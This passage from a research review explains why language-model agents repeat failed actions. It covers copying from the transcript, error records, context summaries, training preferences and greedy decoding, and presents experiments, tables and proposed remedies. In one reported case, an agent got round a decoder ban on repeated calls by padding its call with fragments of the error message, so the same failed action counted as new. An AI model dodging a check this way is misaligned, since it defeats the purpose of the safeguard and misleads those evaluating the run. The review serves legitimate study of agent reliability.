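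In a further experiment, the researchers removed the transcript and gave the model only the task and its current view, which in FrozenLake contains everything the agent needs. They scored each model by its success rate averaged over the steps of the run, which rewards early solutions. Phi-4-reasoning, an open model from Microsoft, scored 48.8 with its transcript and 70.7 without it. It looped in only 1.4% of its steps, so a transcript can evidently hurt an agent without sending it into loops. Qwen3-4B, which looped heavily, did slightly better with the transcript than without it.

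Some loops begin because the agent can't carry out the action it has chosen. The researchers also analysed existing logs of agents that operate a computer's screen. UI-TARS-72B, a model built for such tasks, scored 26.3 on runs without loops and 5.3 on runs with them, and about half of its loop actions were clicks. The researchers suspect that the agent had chosen a button and kept missing it.

Failed actions can also leave an agent without new information. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) tested a model on opening a mechanical lockbox by moving the box's joints. A failed push leaves the box unchanged, so the model sees the same scene again. When the researchers added noise to what the model saw, it looped less, and trials with fewer loops went better. They suggest that the unchanging scene gives the model no cue to try something else, which would explain the loops without reference to stress.

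Reported repetition rates also depend on how repetition is defined. In ALFWorld, no model in *TIDE* exceeded 10.4% on its measure of repetition. Yet *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent trained there with GiGPO, a reinforcement-learning method, spent 45.31% of its steps on repeats. That count includes any step whose action or result had appeared earlier in the run, so walking back to a cupboard the agent had already visited could count as a repeat. Still, the figure shows that training an agent to succeed doesn't by itself remove repetition.

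### Too little exploration in a strong model

*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in environments whose rules they had to discover. In one, the agent must switch on every light in a network, but some lights respond only if certain others are on or off. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest of the more than 15 models tested, solved 44% of these puzzles. It solved every puzzle when the researchers told it how the lights worked, so its difficulty was in working out the rules.

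The researchers read 47 of this model's failed runs and labelled what had gone wrong, with more than one label allowed per run.

| Problem | Runs (of 47) |
|---|---|
| Limited exploration | 38 |
| Losing track of information already gathered | 27 |
| Repeating invalid actions despite feedback | 13 |
| Poor planning | 2 |

Limited exploration was almost three times as common as repeating an invalid action. In a typical case, a light can be switched on only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. The agent switches it on right after light 2, concludes that only light 2 matters, and never tests light 1.

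The labels cover whole runs, and the researchers describe agents that settled early on a poor strategy without testing alternatives, which suggests that their exploration was narrow from near the start. The researchers also plotted the share of solved tasks against the number of steps. For most models, the curve went flat well before the limit (200 steps for the lights). Mostly hard puzzles are left by then, so the curve would flatten even if the agents' exploration had not narrowed.

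In the same environments, some of the weaker models did no better than an agent that picked actions at random, and GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, sometimes did worse. The random agent ignores feedback, but it also never settles on one hypothesis.

### Repetition in runs that succeed

Bouzenia and Pradel studied how much agents' actions varied from one to the next. They counted exact repeats and also labelled a pair of actions divergent if the second didn't follow naturally from the first, as when an agent tries a patch and then goes back to searching the code.

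| Agent | Divergent pairs, successful runs | Divergent pairs, failing runs | Repeats, successful runs | Repeats, failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 26.1% | 16.7% | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| OpenHands | 28.6% | 23.3% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 19.5% | 21.2% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

All three agents repeated themselves more in failing runs, and two of them changed direction more often in successful ones. RepairAgent's failing runs also had more actions that ignored the previous result (6.5%, compared with 0.9% in successful runs). Each agent had only about ten successful runs, so small differences could be due to chance. AutoCodeRover averaged six steps per run, so a few repeated searches could change its figures a lot.

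The study does track how the mix of actions changes during a run. Writing fixes and running tests made up about half of RepairAgent's actions in the first fifth of a run and about 70% after that. This is weak evidence that agents narrow their actions as failures accumulate, because the chart pools successful and failing runs, and the change comes early and then levels off, while failures would have kept accumulating. Agents outside programming shift in a similar way. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), five models in a simulated world with hazards scanned their surroundings early on and later turned to moving around and using objects.

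Stronger models rarely fall into the exact loops that *TIDE* counts, but they still repeat work. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 runs on 300 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in both the Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent harnesses, while MiniMax-M3 and Qwen-3.5 Plus ran only in mini-SWE-agent. The researchers divided each run at the points where the agent changed its patch. If the agent ran the same tests several times between two changes, they counted all but the last of these test runs as waste, because the code had not changed.

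Depending on the model and harness, this happened in 49.67% to 83.00% of the tasks, and MiniMax-M3 did it 5.29 times per task on average. Hu and colleagues give three causes. Some agents hadn't found the right way to start the project's tests and kept hitting the same failure. Others had cut off or misread the output and ran the tests again to see it. The rest were in what Hu and colleagues call a progress stall, where an agent repeats the same diagnosis and reruns the tests although it already has the information it needs.

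Only the stalls resemble perseveration in the sense of holding on to a refuted idea, and the study doesn't report how many of the reruns were stalls. In the study's main example, Claude Code ran one test the same incorrect way eight times and got the same module error each time, but still solved the task. Such episodes can therefore occur during competent work, and their number is a poor guide to whether the agent will fail.

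These reruns were concentrated in the middle and late parts of the runs, but that alone doesn't show that repetition grows with failure. Agents do most of their testing in those parts, so reruns would cluster there even if every test had the same chance of being repeated unnecessarily.

The researchers also found that agents wrote new scripts nearly identical to earlier ones, and this habit was spread more evenly over the runs. Its frequency depended strongly on the harness. Sonnet 4.6 did this in 20.67% of tasks in Claude Code and 51.33% in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code has editing tools that report what they changed, and its instructions discourage creating unnecessary files. In mini-SWE-agent, the model edits through ordinary shell commands that can fail silently, so rewriting the whole script is often easier.

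### Predictability before a loop

The best evidence of a change over time comes from *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, in which Duan, Shieh and colleagues asked whether agents fall into loops suddenly or gradually. For each action, they calculated entropy from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, a single-step measure that *TIDE* also relates to loops. They then compared a sliding window of recent actions with actions from runs that never looped.

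The two groups were compared with the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks their values together and tests whether one group ranks lower than expected by chance. In runs that ended in a loop, entropy fell below the loop-free level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began, as the models' actions became steadily more predictable.

Of the studies of real runs discussed here, this one comes closest to showing narrowing, because it follows runs over time and compares them with a baseline of loop-free runs. That baseline makes a gradual decline hard to explain by task difficulty alone, if difficulty only makes runs longer.

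Predictability and variety of actions are different measures. An agent that edits, tests and reads a file in strict rotation is almost perfectly predictable, yet it uses three kinds of action and would score well on the entropy of its log.

The researchers track entropy by turn but don't count how many turns failed, so the decline in entropy could come from the growing length of the transcript alone. Loop-free runs may also come from easier tasks that produce more varied transcripts.

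Duan and colleagues tried to prevent loops by adjusting the temperature during the run to make actions more varied. The loop rate fell from 26.7% to 22.9% in Klear-8B-SFT, a small model, and from 13.7% to 8.2% in Qwen3-Coder-30B. More than half of the loops remained in both models, which hints that low randomness in choosing actions may not be the only cause, though a stronger increase might have removed nearly all of them.

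## How the record of a failure makes the same action more likely

Duan and colleagues found that agents' actions become more predictable long before a loop begins. One possible cause, which involves nothing like emotion, is that language models tend to repeat what is already in the text. After a failure, the transcript contains the exact words of the failed action.

### Copying from the transcript

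In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier passage matching the latest words and raise the probability of whatever came next there. If the transcript contains a call that writes to the file "reports/march.md" and the model begins a new action with the same words, an induction head makes the same file name more likely. The same year, Jin Xu and colleagues found that the more often a sentence appears in a text, the more likely a model is to write it again.

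Agents need to be able to copy earlier text, because they have to reproduce file names and commands exactly. After a failure, though, the error message should make them less likely to repeat the failed action. Gumaan measured whether the error message or the tendency to copy has the stronger effect.

### Measuring the effect of a failure record

Gumaan built an imitation office with twelve tools for jobs such as finding contacts and writing files. Each test item stops a task at one step and supplies a wrong call, which a fixed rule has made from the correct one, for example by leaving out a required argument or making the tool's name plural. The model doesn't write anything. Gumaan reads off the probability that the model gives to the wrong call, once before the attempt and once after the harness has added the call and its error message to the transcript. The corrective gain is the difference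 between the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o))$$

Here $\pi(a \mid C)$ is the probability that the model writes action $a$ after the text $C$, and $o$ is the error message. A positive $G$ means the failure record made the failed call less likely, which is what the harness is for, and a negative $G$ means the record made it more likely.

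To separate the effect of the words from that of the message, Gumaan also measured the probability after a neutral reply, $o_0$, which acknowledges the call without saying whether it worked:

$$-G = \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_0)) - \log \pi(a \mid C)}_{\text{effect of the words}} + \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o)) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_0))}_{\text{effect of the error message}}$$

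These quantities are in nats. Adding one nat to a log-probability multiplies the probability by about 2.72. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model in the study, the presence of the words added 11.67 nats, which multiplies the probability of the failed call by about 117,000. The error message added another 2.24 nats, a factor of about 9, although one would expect it to lower the probability. Together they added 13.91 nats, which multiplies the probability of repeating the call by 1.1 million.

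Even after an increase by that factor, a call can remain unlikely, because any exact string of about 20 tokens starts out with a very low probability. For example, a probability of one in a hundred million would rise to about one in ninety. The record adds 0.71 nats per token, which roughly doubles each token's probability.

The table gives the results for all six models. The number in each name is the model's parameter count in millions (M) or billions (B).

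| Model | Nats from the words | Nats from the error message | Total towards repeating | Repeat probability, before → after | Greedy decoding repeats the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 21.69 | 2.23 | 23.92 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 16.08 | 2.54 | 18.62 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.91 | 4.00 | 13.91 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.25 | 2.78 | 21.50 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
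| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.42 | 3.26 | 12.41 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11.67 | 2.24 | 13.91 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |

(For Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, the two parts miss the total by less than half a nat, probably because the averages cover slightly different items.)

The record made the failed call more likely in every model. The repeat probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average, but it compares the failed call only with the correct call and two other wrong ones, so it is not the chance that an agent would repeat itself. The last column, based on greedy decoding, is closer to that chance. Greedy decoding never produced the failed call before the attempt, but did so on 19% of items on average afterwards. Nearly all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, and two of the other models never produced the failed call.

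Copying also makes the correct call more likely, because it shares most of its words with the failed one. In SmolLM2-1.7B, however, the correct call gained only 2.30 nats, so it fell further behind the failed one.

The second environment was program repair. Gumaan put one mistake into each solution to a set of short Python problems and gave three of the models the real output of the Python interpreter. The totals were larger because the failed action was a whole function, but the effect per token was again about one nat. Here the error message did reduce the tendency to repeat the action, though only slightly. In SmolLM2-360M, the text of the failed function added 71.02 nats and the error message took away 0.67. These models therefore respond to an error message in the intended direction at least sometimes, but the copying effect is about a hundred times as strong.

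### What strengthens or weakens the effect

In two of the models, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gumaan varied how the harness recorded the failure. The table shows how each change affected the log-probability of repeating the call, compared with the standard record. A negative number means repetition became less likely.

| Change to the record | Change in nats |
|---|---|
| Shorter error message | −0.28 (could be zero) |
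| Longer error message with a hint | −0.20 (could be zero) |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 (could be zero) |
| Error message that quotes the failed call | +0.71 |
| The same call fails twice | +3.33 |
| The same call fails three times | +4.03 |
| A description of the failure replaces the call | −16.37 |
| Only "attempt 1 failed" replaces the call | −18.62 |

Rewriting the message had almost no effect, but removing the words of the call had a very large one. The bare marker worked at least as well as the full description, so the benefit came from removing the words rather than from a better explanation.

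A control run supports this. When the transcript recorded a different wrong call as the failed one, the log-probability of the original wrong call was 13.71 nats lower than under the standard record. If failures in general made models stick to bad ideas, changing which call had failed should have had a smaller effect.

For these two models, the first failure raised the log-probability of the same action by about 19 nats on average, the second by 3.3 and the third by only 0.7. Part of this levelling off must occur because a probability cannot exceed 1. Still, copying alone would produce a jump after the first failure and little change after that, so it fits less well with a decline in variety that continues over dozens of different failed actions.

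### Four remedies

An agent in a real run makes its own mistakes and has several steps to recover. Gumaan therefore let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task, and compared four remedies with the standard harness.

The first remedy replaces the failed call with a short description that the harness generates from its own error data. The second is a ban in the decoder, which blocks the last token of a call that already failed once the model has written all the tokens before it. Blocking the first token would also rule out the corrected call, which usually starts the same way. The third is an instruction not to repeat failed calls, and the fourth is a clean retry, in which the harness deletes the failed step.

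| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failed one | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| "Do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Decoder ban | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Clean retry | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The clean retry caused by far the most repetition. It deletes the failed step, which restores exactly the text that led to it, so greedy decoding produces the same call again. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), an earlier analysis, recommended clearing the context because it models a retry as more error-prone when the failed attempt is still there. A clean retry could do better with some randomness in the decoding, and Gumaan limits the conclusion about clean retries to greedy or nearly greedy decoding.

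Banning repeated actions does not necessarily improve an agent's work. In one task, the model had to write a converted distance to a file and submitted the same invalid call five times. Under the ban, it kept making the call but added an extra argument containing pieces of the error message, so each attempt counted as a new action. The task still failed.

None of the remedies that clearly reduced repetition raised the share of tasks solved. The instruction raised it by 17 percentage points, although its effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance in 24 tasks. Gumaan offers no firm explanation. This model also had a bigger problem than repetition, since 18% of its actions were ordinary sentences where the harness expected a call.

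### The same test in games

Gumaan's follow-up, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), weakens the general claim. It measured the corrective gain for eight models, again with at most 1.7 billion parameters, in Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. On average, the failure record made the failed move more likely by 1.38 nats per token. Qwen3-0.6B accounts for about half of this, and the other seven models average about 0.70.

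The failed move became clearly more likely in only four of the eight models. In three others the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. In Llama-3.2-1B the move became less likely, by 0.66 nats per token, even though the same model had shown a large increase in the office tasks.

The effect also depended on the kind of failure. Illegal moves became more likely after the record (1.61 nats per token), while the estimated change for legal but losing moves was 0.39 and could be zero. The format of the prompt mattered as well. In Sokoban, Qwen2.5-0.5B showed no clear effect in its normal chat format, but illegal moves became more likely by 2.08 nats in the format of RAGEN, a framework for training models on games.

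#### Plausible mistakes and implausible ones

In an analysis that was not part of the original plan, Gumaan then found that the direction of the effect depended on how likely the model had been to make the failed move.

Recording a move in the transcript pulls its probability towards a middle level, whatever it was before. This removes most of the difference between likely and unlikely moves. A gap of 5 nats per token shrinks to about 0.9, so a one-token move that was 150 times as likely as another ends up only about 2.5 times as likely.

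After a failed attempt, the model was more likely to repeat a move it had given a very low probability and less likely to repeat one it had given a high probability. Greedy decoding never chose moves with an initial probability below 1% before the attempt, but chose them in 22% of cases afterwards. For moves with an initial probability above 30%, the rate fell from 91% to 38%. Describing the failed move without using its words left the model's original preference mostly intact, which prevented the new repeats of unlikely moves but let greedy decoding repeat 60% of the likely ones.

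Any change of context would produce some flattening, and Gumaan points out that the corrective gain itself includes the earlier probability. Comparing the two kinds of record is more informative, because both describe the same failure but only one contains the move.

This matters because agents in real runs fail with actions they were likely to choose. The wrong calls in the office came from fixed rules, and the models would rarely have written them unprompted. When Gumaan used the models' own likely mistakes in the games, the record lowered the share of these mistakes that greedy decoding repeated, from 66% to 32%. Gumaan has not run this comparison on tool calls, but the game result changes how to read the earlier one. In the shop repair, the rounding edit was the model's own first idea, so the failure record would probably make that edit less likely than it was at step 3. A repeat would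 show that the model's original preference had survived, with some help from copying.

#### Where the tendency comes from

To find out which stage of training produces the effect, Gumaan tested five versions of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, already showed an effect of 0.52 nats per token. Training on example answers changed this little. Preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, changed it most, reducing it to 0.12, which is not clearly different from zero.

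Preference training removed the push towards repetition that came from copying, which went from +0.49 to −0.23 nats per token. It did not make error messages discourage repetition. After training, the failure message added 0.35 nats towards repeating the move, compared with a neutral reply. The result covers one family of models at one size, so it's unclear whether the training method or the particular examples made the difference.

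#### The remedies again

The remedies worked only in part. The "do not repeat" instruction again had no measurable effect on the probability of the failed move. The description again removed 76% of the effect on average, but it made the failed move more likely in two of the eight models. In free play by two of the smaller models, 72% of failed moves exactly repeated an earlier failed move under the standard harness, compared with 75% with the description and 94% with the clean retry. The decoder ban cut exact repeats to 3%, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79% because the models replaced each banned move with another illegal one.

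### Larger models

All of these results come from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind leading agents. Within each family, the larger model showed a smaller effect in the office tasks because it copied less. A line fitted to the six models reaches zero effect at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan advises against relying on this estimate.

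Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on repeated attempts at mathematics and programming problems, with the previous attempt in view. Without feedback, the models repeated a wrong answer 62.8% of the time. In programming, an answer counted as a repeat if it produced the same error output. When the harness also reported the outcome, the rate fell to 35.9%. Feedback therefore reduces repetition in models of this size. It helped most in programming, where it included the failed tests, and least in mathematics, where it only stated that the answer was wrong.

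The more demanding comparison is with fresh attempts, in which the model sees no earlier answer. The table shows how often the models gave the same wrong answer as before. It pools all attempts, so hard problems count for more than in the averages above.

| Model | Problems | Fresh attempts | Previous answer and feedback in view | Previous answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 16.6% | 60.9% | 73.4% |
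| Qwen3-8B | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 23.3% | 41.8% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Programming (MBPP+) | 40.9% | 55.4% | 85.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 21.0% | 56.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 9.7% | 27.4% | 47.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Programming (MBPP+) | 38.2% | 36.4% | 78.9% |

In five of six cases, a model made the same mistake more often when it could see its failed answer and the feedback than when it started fresh. The increase was smallest on MBPP+, where the model already made the same mistake in about 40% of fresh attempts. This fits the pattern in the games, where the record raised the probability of unlikely mistakes more than that of likely ones.

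In mathematics, removing the previous answer and keeping only the feedback cut Qwen3-8B's repeats from 51.6% to 12.4% and raised the share of correct next attempts from 30.9% to 53.0%. The gain was less consistent in programming, where Olmo-3-7B corrected more of its programs when it could see them, perhaps because fixing one line requires knowing the others. The models answered questions without tools and saw only their latest attempt, so the study's conditions differ from those of a long agent run.

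The evidence on the largest models concerns copying of earlier answers that were not reported as failures. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as if the models had given them earlier. With five such answers in the conversation, the models' accuracy on programming problems fell by 36% on average. Their solutions also became less varied, even when the inserted answer was correct. When asked for 50 solutions to each of five programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally wrote between 3 and 45 different ones per problem. After seeing one correct solution five times, it wrote the same program 50 times for three of the problems. GPT-4.1 still varied its solutions considerably on four of the five.

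Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models in the same study, answered difficult four-option science questions 50 times each. The entropy of its answers fell from 1.16 bits with no copies of a wrong answer to 1.00 with two, 0.68 with five and 0.48 with ten. People attribute this kind of narrowing to stress in agents, but here it happened without any error messages, threats or failed actions.

The set-up may exaggerate the effect. When someone asks the same question five times and accepts the same answer each time, that is evidence that they want that answer. The copies were also identical, whereas an agent that tries eight different rounding edits leaves eight different texts in its transcript. Copying could still favour what those edits have in common, but these studies didn't measure that.

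In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for copying inside models that act over many turns. They examined attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. As the transcript grew, the models attended more to their own earlier replies, while their attention to results from the environment stayed about the same. Words in a new reply attended strongly to words at the same position in earlier replies, as one would expect if the model were using those replies as a template.

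Behavioural results also suggest that copying hurts the agent, which attention patterns alone don't prove. Over eight games and simulated tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 on average with its full transcript and 68.9 when the harness regularly cleared the older turns. GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 64.6 to 71.1. Clearing old turns removes successes as well as failures, so these results don't isolate the effect of failure.

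A small comparison of two models in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026) suggests that the tendency also varies with model size. For each wording of the error message, the larger model, a Llama, needlessly repeated a failed request at most once, while the smaller, a Qwen, did so 23 to 26 times, even when the message included instructions for what to do next.

### Repeating an action that has left the transcript

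Agents also repeat actions when the record of them is lost. A long run can exceed the amount of text a model can read, so many harnesses replace the older part of the transcript with a summary, which may leave out actions the agent has already tried.

Chen and colleagues found in *DeLoop* that Qwen3-8B looped about twice as often when it worked from summaries. To test whether the missing record of the agent's latest completed call was responsible, they rebuilt its context at 300 points after a summary and sampled its next action eight times, with and without that record. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

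Two features of the calls in *DeLoop* may explain why this result differs from Gumaan's first study, where taking away the words made repetition much less likely. The agent had chosen the calls itself, and the 48.8% shows how strongly it favoured them with no record in view. The games study found that a record makes strongly favoured actions less likely. The calls had also returned a result, not necessarily an error, so an agent that could see the result often had no reason to repeat the call.

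The wording of the record made little difference here. In a separate test at 150 points where the agent had looped, the agent repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% with neither.

A record doesn't always prevent a repeat, however. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its context. Agents looped in 57.3% of runs with ordinary summaries, 52.0% with summaries that listed every call, and 62.7% with summaries that included a ledger of tried actions. The problem also affects stronger models, since summaries made Gemini 3.1 Pro loop 2.9 times as often.

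Emotion-like states are a poor explanation for this kind of repetition, because the agent repeated itself more when it could see less of its past.

*Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows how this happens, using replays from 590 points where a harness had summarised the transcript of MiniMax-M3. At each point, the agent continued several times from the same state, sometimes with the fuller transcript and sometimes with the summary. At 344 of these points, the agent made more calls that failed or repeated earlier ones when it had the summary. The average increase was a modest 0.35 such calls in the next three actions.

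In one case, the agent was going through payment requests in a simulated app. With the full transcript, all five continuations checked the next page, found it empty, and went on with the requests they had already loaded. With the summary, four of five tried to use stored data that no longer existed, got an error, and fetched the first page again. Repeating the fetch was sensible because the agent had lost information it needed.

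Two other studies also found that summarizing the context hurt agents. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents solved fewer tasks after repeated summaries even though they could look up everything the summaries had left out. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 took extra steps after summaries, apparently to reconstruct what was missing.

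A fault in the harness can look like a fault in the agent. *T1* (2026) reports that, during the training of an agent to work in a terminal, a wrong length setting made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail, leaving the agent with a short fragment of its history. The agent redid finished work, and its average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Someone reading only the list of actions could easily have called this perseveration. To distinguish a harness fault from perseveration, a researcher needs the text the model read before each action, which a log of commands and results does not contain.

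## Why models settle on a few actions before any failure

Copying can only strengthen an action that is already in the transcript, so it doesn't explain why an agent starts with a poor approach. In *Failure as a Process*, the typical failed run had made its decisive error before any result exposed it. The preferences a model learned in training and the low randomness of its decoding both affect its choices from the first step. Researchers have studied these two causes in mathematical reasoning, where no tool returns an error, and in repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs.

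### Loops in mathematical reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same string of 30 tokens at least 20 times. All nine models looped with greedy decoding. The table shows the share of looping answers for two model families, by model size.

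| Family | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, with its teacher QwQ-32B | 30% | 10% | 4% |

Smaller models looped more. The two OpenThinker3 models were also distilled, meaning their developers trained them on the answers of a larger "teacher" model, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. The 1.5B student looped in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 4%, so the researchers conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops.

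They also compared hard problems with easy ones. From each 15-problem exam, they took the five problems a model solved most often at temperature 0.8 and the five it solved least often, and measured looping on them at temperature zero. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, but the two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. The Phi-4 models often found the answer and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", which is more likely on problems they can solve.

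One problem was to find the probability that, when twelve letters are put into six pairs, the alphabetically last pair contains G. The student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that the letters in each pair are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut off its text just before the final loop and had the student and the teacher each continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's contained a useful new insight. The student could still write true sentences about the problem, but it gave very little probability to the ones that would have moved the solution forward.

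### Why the likeliest step can lead in a circle

Pipis and colleagues prove a short result, their Proposition 3.1, that shows how training can produce this preference. Suppose that the training text contains $n$ equally common kinds of situation. In each kind, the text takes the right next step with probability $1-p$ and an easy circular step, such as restating the problem, with probability $p$. The right step differs between situations, but the circular step is always the same. Now suppose that the model can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use one set of probabilities for all of them: $q_0$ for the circular step and $q_i$ for the step that is right in situation $i$. Training then minimises the average loss

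$$\ell = -p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. A loss of this form is smallest when each probability equals the frequency of that step in the training text, so

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

The circular step keeps its full probability, while the right step shares its probability with all the steps the model confuses with it.

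If the model gives restating the problem a probability of $p = 0.3$, and the right step is one of five that it can't tell apart, each of the five gets 0.7/5 = 0.14. Moving forward has a total probability of 70%, but greedy decoding compares single steps, so it picks the restatement, at 0.30. The model then faces the same choice and restates the problem again. With $n$ confusable steps, this happens whenever $p$ is larger than $(1-p)/n$, which for $p = 0.3$ means three or more steps.

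In the shop repair, the circular step would be another rounding edit. If the model gives that edit a 30% probability and gives each of five other places to look for the fault 14%, greedy decoding picks the rounding edit, even though the total probability of looking elsewhere is 70%.

Temperature changes the outcome only in part. The table applies the formula for temperature to this example.

| Temperature | Circular step | Right step | Four wrong steps together |
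|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 62% |

Raising the temperature breaks the loop, but the probability of the right step can never rise above one in six, because at a very high temperature all six steps become equally likely. So after the model leaves the loop, it mostly tries wrong steps.

To test this, the researchers trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on walks through simple mazes. Each maze has a start point that leads to a junction with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. At every point, the training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the junction is hard to learn, because the model has to work out which branch ends at the goal. Every other point has a single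 way forward. With greedy decoding, the trained model kept moving between the start and the junction and reached the goal in 5.48% of mazes, below the 20% it would get by picking a branch at random. Shorter branches made the right one easier to learn, and the loops almost disappeared.

The proposition describes an extreme case where the model can't distinguish the steps at all. Real reasoning is also hard to divide into a fixed list of options, so Pipis and colleagues can't measure the probabilities in a language model as they can in the maze. The letter-pair problem fits the explanation but is only one example.

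### Mistakes that come back at the same point

A model can also loop when no choice is hard. In another version of the maze, the training walks pick one of the five branches at random, follow it to the end, and go back to the start if it was the wrong one. A perfect learner would give each branch a 20% probability on every visit to the junction. The trained model's probabilities were off by a few percentage points, and the branches that were slightly more likely on one visit tended to be more likely on the next. With greedy decoding, the model entered its favourite branch 11.84 times per maze on average and reached the goal in only 44.43% of mazes.

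Copying can't fully explain this. The top-ranked branch was the same on 80.46% of consecutive visits, which could be because the model had just written it. But the second-ranked branch was also the same on 60.29% of them, even though greedy decoding never chose it, so there was nothing in the text to copy. If the errors were unrelated, both figures would be roughly 20%. When the researchers changed the training walks to slightly favour unvisited branches, the model stopped revisiting branches altogether under greedy decoding.

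OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, noticed the resulting contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake about five more times. In an agent's log, this would look like perseveration.

A failed choice can even become the most likely one because it failed. In a maze with ten branches, the training walks chose the right branch half of the time and each of four wrong branches 12.5% of the time, and they never entered the other five. After the model tries a wrong branch and returns to the junction, it can recognise that branch from the text. Its best estimate for that branch is 12.5%, the rate at which the training walks took such branches. It can't tell the other nine apart, so they share the remaining 87.5%, or about 9.7% each. The branch that just failed is now more likely than any other single branch. Pipis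 and colleagues suggest this is why their model reached the goal in only 15.0% of these mazes with greedy decoding, compared with 79.8% at temperature 1.

A loop can become more likely to continue the longer it runs. In the maze with the jumps back to the start, the researchers replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only loops. After this change, the model's probability of going back rose towards 1 as a loop continued, whereas without those walks it stayed at about 0.3. Ordinary training text also contains passages that repeat many times, which may be why the looping agents in *TIDE* were almost certain of their next action.

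### What a higher temperature repairs

Developers of reasoning models advise against sampling with low randomness. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for R1, partly to prevent endless repetition, and that Qwen3's developers advise against greedy decoding.

How much a higher temperature helps depends on the size of the learning error. In the maze where the model's only fault was a slight, persistent preference, every positive temperature tested raised its success to about 99%, and at temperature 1 its walks were as long as those of a perfect learner. In the maze with a hard choice, raising the temperature cut the looping but left the model inefficient. Even after training on walks that sometimes explored wrong branches, it reached the goal in only 72.25% of mazes at temperature 1, and its walks were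 2.74 times as long as a perfect learner's. The OpenThinker3 students were also inefficient on the mathematics problems. They rarely looped at high temperatures, but their answers were still longer than the teacher's.

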